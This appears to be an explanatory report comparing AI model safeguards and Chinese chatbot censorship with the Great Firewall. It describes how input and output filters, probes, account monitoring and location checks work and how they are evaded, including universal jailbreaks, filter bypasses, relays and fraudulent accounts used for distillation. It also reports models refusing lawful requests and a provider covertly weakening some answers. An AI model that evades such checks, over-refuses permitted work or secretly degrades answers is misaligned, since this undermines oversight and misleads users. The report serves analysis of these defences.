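Other companies now use similar methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a two-stage system scans all conversations with the three GPT-5.6 models. The first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether the text is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, called a safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk content. Cunningham and colleagues note that their own first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic.

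The two more capable models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a further check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm from the classifiers only delays the answer. OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

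OpenAI tested the whole system on deliberately difficult examples, and it caught 94.8% of the high-risk ones in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Google's researchers explain that cybersecurity is hard to filter because harmful prompts look very similar to requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat similar to ordinary programming questions.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let the model solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

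Even so, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

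These results look worse than those of Anthropic's bounty programme, but the two can't be compared directly because the programmes covered different subjects and the institute's testers knew much more about the system they were attacking. Two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) examines probes that check prompts for cyberattacks. The findings helped Google introduce such probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covered only input filters.

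The researchers also tested a two-stage system with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores and treats those with very high scores as harmful. A language model judges only the uncertain cases in between. When the language model judged about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. In a separate comparison, a combination did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

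Long prompts caused difficulties for probes that average their scores over a whole document, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. Kramár and colleagues designed new probes to address this. One uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Another averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest window's average, which resembles Anthropic's averaging over a short stretch of text. These changes helped with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the filter.

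### What happens after a flag

A filter can flag something without ending the conversation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated checks on every request. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes these checks as deliberately conservative. One reason for the caution, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, is that without its safeguards Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public.

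At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, which answers instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%.

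Anthropic still deliberately restricts how Fable 5 responds to many questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. It also lists blocks that have little to do with dangerous knowledge in these fields, such as blocks on attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning and on a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models.

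### Monitoring accounts

The filters described so far mostly check one exchange or conversation at a time. Someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations may never write anything a filter would block. OpenAI therefore also looks at behaviour across whole accounts. If an account reaches a certain level of risk, automated systems, and sometimes people, examine it in more detail. The company may then monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of answers, restrict access to certain abilities or ban the user.

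OpenAI tells users that risky activity can lead to temporary extra checks on every request they send to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, its programming tool, can affect requests in ChatGPT, and new risky activity can extend the checks. GPT-6 Astra is also trained to refuse more kinds of cybersecurity requests from users whom OpenAI considers higher-risk. Security and biology researchers who verify their identity can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

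Account-level measures can overblock when many people share an account. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send all its customers' requests through one account, so banning that account would affect everyone who uses the app, much as an IP block affects every site at a shared address. OpenAI lets these companies attach a customer identifier to each request, so it can act against one person without affecting the others.

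## What happened when Chinese chatbots had to apply state censorship?

American AI companies decide most of what their filters block. Companies that offer a chatbot in China have to follow the state's content rules, so the government that runs the Great Firewall also limits what these chatbots may output.

### What the law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public there are exempt. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out a long list of banned content, including obscenity and ethnic hatred, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, and "fake and harmful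 information".

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so in law a chatbot's answer is much like something the company published itself. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

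Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. By November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration that the internet regulator requires before a public launch.

Article 20 lets the regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. The article does not mention the Firewall, but the blocks on chat.openai.com that GFWeb recorded in 2023 fit the description. China can therefore cut off access to a foreign chatbot, but it holds the provider of a domestic one responsible for each answer.

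*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among its drafters. Providers must check what users type with keywords, classifiers and other means, and must announce that they will act against users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, for example by suspending their service. An appendix on safety assessments recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly.

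Under the same standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to the model's raw output, before any other processing, so a provider can meet the threshold and still need filters for the rest. The standard also limits refusals to questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. The appendix recommends at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. A chatbot that avoided Chinese politics altogether would do badly on the questions it should answer.

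China has since added rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality, such as AI companions. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Article 8 bans providers from offering certain content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the rules cover only services with ongoing emotional interaction, so ordinary assistants remain under the 2023 Measures.

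### Why companies do the filtering

The Firewall's border filters cannot carry out domestic censorship. Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship* describes how the state leaves that task to the companies that run apps and platforms. The companies accept it as a condition of operating in China.

The government sometimes orders companies to remove specific material. In August 2023, for example, it told platforms to delete content related to a band called Slap. But it does not supply a complete blocklist, and studies have repeatedly found that companies' lists differ. Batke and Edelson argue that withholding an official list makes sense for the state, since a company that had one could excuse any omission by saying it had followed the list. Without one, a company unsure where the limit lies may block anything close to it.

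Companies also have a reason not to block too much, because users prefer a service that works. The authorities therefore check on them. In 2020 the internet regulator commissioned an automated system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and record how they reacted.

Chatbot companies can censor through training and through separate input and output filters, which open-weight copies of their models lack.

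### Eighty questions for five chatbots

The most detailed study of these separate filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 versions.

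Between March 9 and 16, 2025, the researchers tested every version five times on each of five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, for a total of 6,000 tests, not counting repeats. For each test, a program opened a new chat, typed the question as a person would, and saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers, which they could decrypt because they controlled the browser.

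The researchers needed records of both the screen and the traffic because the screen alone could be misleading. When DeepSeek blocked a question, the page showed a short reply with no warning, so a user could not tell whether it came from a filter or from the model. But the traffic contained an error that identified the content filter. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers looked for other signs, such as a pop-up that suggested a change of subject.

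All the chatbots could search the web before answering, so the companies could block at several points. An input block came before any search or answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after the search returned results but before the answer began, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped the search itself. An output block came after the server had sent some or all of the answer.

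The table counts a version as blocked if the service blocked it at any stage in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
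| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 6% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many versions as Doubao, although both companies are subject to the same law. Such a difference would be expected if each company draws up its own list. The Firewall's DNS blocklist, by contrast, was the same on both networks that GFWatch tested. The table leaves out refusals by the model itself, so it does not show that Doubao answers more freely.

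Blocking also varied by language, and every service blocked the fewest questions in English. At the input stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's English filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, yet Qwen usually answered both in full when the researchers asked them in Chinese.

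### Why input blocks were consistent and output blocks were not

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 versions five times each, for a total of 165 input blocks. All four services consistently blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Baidu-Chat is hard to compare because it produced only one input block in the whole experiment.

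Output blocks were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions that led to an output block at least once across the five services, only 29 (8%) did so in all five runs.

The difference comes from the text each filter checks. An input filter checks the same text whenever someone repeats a question. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at this stage contained at least one combination of terms that triggered the filter by itself, much as in older keyword censorship. An output filter checks a newly generated answer each time, which may differ in wording or facts.

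An output filter can be reliable when nearly any correct answer contains a filtered term. DeepSeek let the question "Who is the leader of China?" through, but its output filter blocked the answer in at least four of the five runs in each language because nearly any correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. Kimi blocked the same question at the input stage in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese.

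Most questions allow more varied answers. Suppose that each answer to a question has a probability p of triggering the output filter, and that the five runs are independent. Then:

chance of a block in all five runs = p⁵

chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If p is 0.5, the chance of five blocks in five tries is about 3%, while the chance of at least one is about 97%. Such a question would almost always count as blocked in the table, but almost never as consistently blocked. Even if p is 0.9, the chance of five blocks is only 59%. The results will vary even if the filter works the same way every time, because the chatbot's answers vary.

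Baidu-Chat's figures fit this pattern. It blocked 504 times, and 396 of those were output blocks. Among the 186 versions it blocked at least once, it averaged 2.7 blocks per version in five runs.

The input filters resemble the Firewall's DNS injection, which also compares a fixed piece of text with a blocklist. The output filters have no counterpart in DNS injection, because a site's name does not change between requests.

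### Answers that disappeared from the screen

The services sent each answer in small pieces while the model was still generating it. If the output filter of DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi flagged the answer partway through, the service stopped the answer and the page replaced any visible text with an error message. By then, much of the answer had often reached the user's machine.

On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. Kimi's blocked answers tended to stop earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the entire answer even when blocking it, but the browser displayed only part of the text, sometimes just a word or two.

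In one test, Qwen's server sent a complete reply to the question about China's leader. The reply named Xi Jinping and described his position, but the screen showed only a message about a connection problem and a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

When a service blocked a question after searching the web, it had also already sent the links it found to the user's machine. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question and Qwen about 5. The researchers examined the 33 domains that appeared most often in the services' results and found that seven were inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia's and the *New York Times*'s. Some of the chatbots were therefore collecting links to sites that the Firewall blocks.

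The Firewall's DNS injectors can't hold back the real answer, but a chatbot company could do so until its filter had checked the whole text. Ablove and colleagues point out that companies have to balance effective filtering against the delay for users. The leaks happen because the chatbot shows the answer as the model writes it.

The researchers also managed to get past the filters for every question that the services had blocked.

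### What the study leaves open

The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship. The results also describe the services as they were in March 2025, and companies often update their models and websites. The researchers did not report tests from mainland China. In February 2025 they had run the questions on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where they found the same websites and equally consistent input blocking.

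The study did not set out to examine trained refusals, but the researchers noticed 57 short refusals that came from the models themselves. On average, a question that drew one did so in only about three of five runs. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* studied such refusals using 145 political questions and found far more from Chinese models than from others.

### Later measurements

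Tests of newer models show that at least some of these filters remained in use. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied state propaganda, but it also asked models to write social media posts about 50 factual claims critical of China, using four prompts for each claim. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts to its model Kimi K3, separately from any refusals by the model itself.

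Kimi K3 wrote a post that kept the claim intact in only 24% of cases, compared with 88% for uncontroversial political claims. The filter's blocks caused a little over a third of the failures. In the rest, the model itself declined to write the post or weakened the claim.

Other companies' results again varied widely. On the same two sets of claims, DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 96% to 18%, while GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99% to 92%. Quelle and colleagues could not determine how much of DeepSeek's drop came from training and how much from filtering.

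Political filters can also block questions that have nothing to do with politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave models extracts from companies' annual reports and asked about topics such as revenue and business segments. Three DeepSeek models each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. They returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) had recorded from DeepSeek's API in early 2025. Another Chinese model, GLM 5, refused a question about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

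The final data contained only 18 such refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese companies (0.08%). That total excludes 20 questions that Kimi K2.6 refused on Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo with no apparent political content. The same model answered all 20 when Spörer reached it by a different route. The refusals therefore depended partly on how a user reached the model, which suggests that a separate filter caused them.

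*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics sensitive in China, for both English and Chinese prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 were much more likely to refuse when the request was about China.

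These models also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the organising was meant to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed posts that could lead to collective action more readily than posts that criticised the state.

However, the models also refused some simple criticism, even though they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies find it cheaper to block broadly than to risk leaving prohibited content available. Batke and Edelson say something similar about social media platforms. The experiment cannot show whether regulation caused the pattern. It also cannot show whether the pattern came from the models or the filters, because the researchers counted blocks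 by a service as refusals.

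## Does blocking by location keep people away from an AI model?

People in China who want a chatbot without political filters, or a better programming assistant, often turn to American models. The Firewall blocks some foreign AI services, including ChatGPT's site since 2023, and the American companies also turn away users in mainland China. According to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves users there.

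A company that rejects connections from Chinese network addresses is doing something close to IP blocking. AI companies have added further checks because they can learn so little from the address alone.

### From addresses to identity documents

A user in Shanghai who connects through a proxy or VPN server in Singapore appears to be in Singapore. Account checks require things that are harder to obtain than a foreign IP address. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that people who register with Anthropic need a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address.

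In September 2025 Anthropic extended its rules to cover ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through their ownership from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. For example, a software firm in Singapore may not use Claude if a Dutch holding company owns 60% of it and a Beijing company owns all of the holding company. This applies even if the firm's staff, bank and network address are all in Singapore.

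Anthropic says Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad. Such companies might use Claude to build applications for the military or to improve AI models that compete with American ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Only certain uses or signs of abuse trigger these checks. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service with identity checks this strict.

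| Check | What the provider learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the last server on the route is | Where the user is |
| Phone and payment | That someone has a number and card from an accepted country | Whether that person is the user |
| Ownership | Who controls the company that signed up | Who else uses its account |
| Photo ID and selfie | That someone passed the check | Who uses the account afterwards |

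### Between two barriers

If someone in China opens an American chatbot's site directly, the Firewall may block the connection. If it doesn't, the provider may see a Chinese address and refuse service. A VPN server abroad can get past both address checks, because the Firewall handles only a connection to the VPN server and the provider receives only a connection from it. The provider's account checks still apply.

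People in China can generally keep accounts with ChatGPT and other Western services if they take some precautions, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic is stricter, and Chinese users often complain that it has suspended them without warning.

Large companies have more ways around a location block than individuals do. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, writes that Anthropic stepped up its detection after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs.

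### The relay business

Many users get around the barriers by paying a relay service, a proxy business that resells access to an AI model to people the model's provider does not serve. The customer sends a prompt to the relay's server, the relay forwards it to the provider under one of its own accounts, and the answer comes back the same way. Chinese developers call these businesses "transfer stations".

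The relays use ordinary technology. In *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, Cimpanu (2026) explains that companies use similar servers to store the results of AI queries and reduce their costs. The programmer Willison (2026) says many relays run on legitimate products for spreading requests over several accounts.

The Chinese term also covers businesses that have permission to resell. In *热点回应丨如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站”*, published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 杨 (2026) distinguishes licensed cloud platforms, resellers that buy official access in bulk, and black-market services that divide shared accounts among customers. This classification comes from a specialist at China Mobile, which runs its own licensed platform.

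Qian describes the unauthorised trade as a supply chain in which most participants never deal with one another directly. Merchants gather accounts, phone numbers and means of payment, some of them fraudulent. Relay operators use these to run their servers and sell access to programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a provider blocks one relay, another can still use the same suppliers and serve the same customers.

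Some resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

In September 2026, some press reports put the number of relay servers at about 10,800 and others at more than 80,000. Both figures come from the security company Team Cymru. Markovic (2026) explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days of scanning, and that the count later passed 80,000. The increase may partly reflect further scanning, so it does not show that the market grew sevenfold.

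The published details refer to the smaller count. Nearly all of those relays ran one of two related programs. They were on 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11% of them, so a provider that blocked any one hosting company's addresses would have missed most relays.

The number of servers is weak evidence of how many people use them or what for. Cimpanu reports that Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers and found that they mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services. In one cluster in the United States, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. Over eight days, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

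Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4 gigabytes. Markovic notes that this could be large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers. A programming assistant that sends a lot of code with each request and gets back a short correction would produce similar traffic.

Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, which found that many secretly substituted other models for the ones customers had paid for. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% through the official API. Location rules can therefore keep people away from a model even when they believe they have got around the rules.

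Relays can also be dangerous to use. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), describes tests of more than 400 relays by a group that includes Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nine of the relays inserted malicious code.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Some relay customers want American models' answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to distil their models.

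Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
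| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. DeepSeek's prompts included requests for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

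The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the network's accounts are among the 24,000.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It describes its evidence but doesn't release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

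In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The US agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

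Some of the agencies' dates cannot be right. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Qian argues that Anthropic and an April 2026 White House memo wrongly presented the relay market as a tool of a few AI companies, when academics, programmers and hobbyists use it too. But companies that distil models can use the same market as everyone else, and Anthropic's own account describes a network with both kinds of customer.

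At least one distillation campaign reached Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Its only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was distillation. The US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### What the Chinese authorities did

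Qian notes that a relay is illegal under Chinese rules unless its operator has registered it and put it through a security assessment, though most small relays go unpunished. On June 8, 2026, the Ministry of State Security issued a public warning about relays. 王 (2026), in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*, reports for the state broadcaster that the ministry was worried about operators that resell users' data or send it abroad without the required assessment. The ministry acknowledged that relays help users get round restrictions on network access, authorisation and cross-border transfers. It advised people to choose authorised platforms but did not announce a ban.

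The best-documented police action took place in Shanghai, a little earlier. According to 中国新闻周刊, police held a relay operator in criminal detention for 37 days, then released the operator on bail. In a May 2026 notice closing the service, the operator said the detention was for illegally obtaining API access to AI models. The operator expected to be convicted. If the notice appeared in May, the detention must have begun by late April.

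钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an August article on a Chinese technology site, instead dates the arrest to May. It also describes relay operators as queuing up to enter police stations, which suggests more cases but doesn't give a number.

Several operators closed their relays after the Shanghai news, and some wholesalers began demanding an internet business licence from new resellers. A Chinese lawyer told the magazine that bypassing a foreign platform's technical protections could count as intrusion into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. If courts agree, Chinese law will help protect the access controls of American companies that refuse to serve China.

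Qian had written in May that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to keep developers away from advanced American models. One detention over how an operator obtained access, followed by a warning about data, is consistent with that view.

### What a ban costs

IP blocking has two weaknesses that location rules share. An address says little about who is behind it, and a relay can replace a banned account much as a proxy can move to a new address. But replacements cost money. If a new account costs c and handles n requests before the provider bans it, bans add this much to the cost of each request:

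extra cost per request = c / n

Anthropic's figures work out to about 690 exchanges per account. If a replacement account costs $10, a price chosen only for illustration, a ban after 690 exchanges adds about 1.45 cents to the cost of each exchange. That extra cost doubles to 2.9 cents if the provider detects the account after half as many exchanges, or if stricter checks double the price of an account.

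A relay can spread the cost of a banned account over all its customers, whereas an individual who loses a personal account bears all of it. Bans may therefore push people who would otherwise open their own accounts towards relays, where the provider knows less about them.

Stricter checks can also shift harm to other people. Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks for accounts that others will use. Criminals could later reuse those people's faces and documents for financial fraud.

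### What a provider can see that a censor can't

Unlike a censor who finds a proxy's address, an AI provider has the prompts and answers, and it can compare accounts, payments and timing.

Distillation may be impossible to detect from any single account, since a few hundred exchanges would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

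The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would normally produce. They want AI companies and cloud providers to share what they find, because each company may see only a small part of a campaign spread over several services. They also advise subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful.

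But detection takes time. The three companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude by the time Anthropic published its account. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

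When a relay passes a request on to the provider, the model still runs on the provider's servers or those of its cloud partners, and the provider's input and output filters can still check the text. For these requests, Qian goes too far in arguing that relays weaken safety monitoring because the relay operator, not the provider, controls inference (the running of the model). But the relay does hide who wrote the text. One account may contain requests from dozens of people, and one person's requests may be spread over many accounts, which makes it harder to recognise a harmful project from its separate parts.

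### Models that need no provider

Location rules have no effect on an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, because the developer sees no IP address and has no account to ban. The files still have to reach the user, and the Firewall has blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 2023. But a file has to cross the border only once, because people inside the country can then copy it.

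Distillation may transfer some of a restricted model's abilities to an open-weight one. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them would spread dangerous abilities beyond any one government's control.

Open-weight models have not yet removed the demand for restricted ones. Jiang reports that although Chinese companies have made progress, Chinese developers still seek out American models because those models are better at coding. People who need the better models still have to get past the provider's restrictions.

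China may also restrict access to its own models. TechNews' *中國擬限制外國存取先進模型，找阿里巴巴、字節跳動、智譜開會討論* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits could keep future models from being published, but people abroad would still have the files they have already downloaded.

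## Is a forged DNS answer like a model's altered answer?

A forged DNS answer makes a block look like a technical fault, and DNS servers outside China sometimes store the answer and pass it on to their own users. AI models can also hide a restriction, and they can pick up censored material that was never meant for them, but so far the two have mostly happened separately.

### Open and hidden restrictions

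| Restriction | What the user receives | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged DNS answer | A false address, then an error | That something failed, but not why |
| Open refusal | A statement that the model won't help | Yes |
| Answer removed with a notice | Part of an answer, then a message in its place | Yes, if the message gives the real reason |
| Request passed to a weaker model | A complete answer from another model | Only if the company or app shows the switch |
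| Answer weakened by a hidden safeguard | A complete but worse answer | No |
| Answer slanted by training data | A complete, fluent answer | No |

An open refusal has little in common with a forged DNS answer. A removed answer is more similar if the notice shown to the user is misleading, as when Qwen showed a connection error after its filter had caught a reply.

When a company passes a request to a weaker model, the user gets a full answer whether or not the company discloses the switch. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 9, 2026), Anthropic promised to tell users every time a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

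Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in the model's 319-page system card but not in the announcement. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording. If a user asked for help developing advanced language models, for example by designing the chips that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The company listed three methods: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small set of weights. It expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

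Fortune (2026) summarises the critics' objection: a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic gave way the next day. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. (The article describes the hidden version as a switch to a less capable model, but the original card ruled that out.)

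Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and now treats all four subjects the same way. In the company's own apps, an Opus model takes over and the user is told which model answered. Developers who use the API receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to automatic switching. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, also from Anthropic, says that users can turn switching off, and then a block pauses the conversation.

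A notice can still fail to reach users of another company's product. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on the programming editor Cursor's forum, a user suspected that Opus was answering some requests instead of Fable 5. Someone replied that the editor kept showing Fable 5 and that only the usage or billing breakdown revealed the switch.

Fable 5's original hidden safeguard is the closest AI counterpart to DNS injection. Both act on selected requests as they arrive, and both return something that looks like an ordinary result. The hidden safeguard is harder to notice, though. A forged address never leads to the site, so the user knows something is wrong, but a user who gets a weakened answer may rely on it. One poor answer is weak evidence of the safeguard, because models also give poor answers without it. To confirm that the safeguard was acting,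 the user would have to compare many answers with those of the same model without it.

Security is one argument for hiding a restriction, because an attacker who sees a notice learns that the filter has reacted. The US agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers relies on the same reasoning. But hidden changes harm anyone the provider wrongly suspects, since that person doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

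### False answers stored abroad

Resolvers abroad can receive the Firewall's forgeries when their queries enter or cross China. Hoang and colleagues found false records for about 77,000 censored domains, roughly a quarter of the 311,000 that GFWatch detected, in popular public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's. The figure does not measure how many people received a false answer or how long the records lasted. The researchers propose using what they know about the forgeries to recognise false records and delete them from the resolvers' caches.

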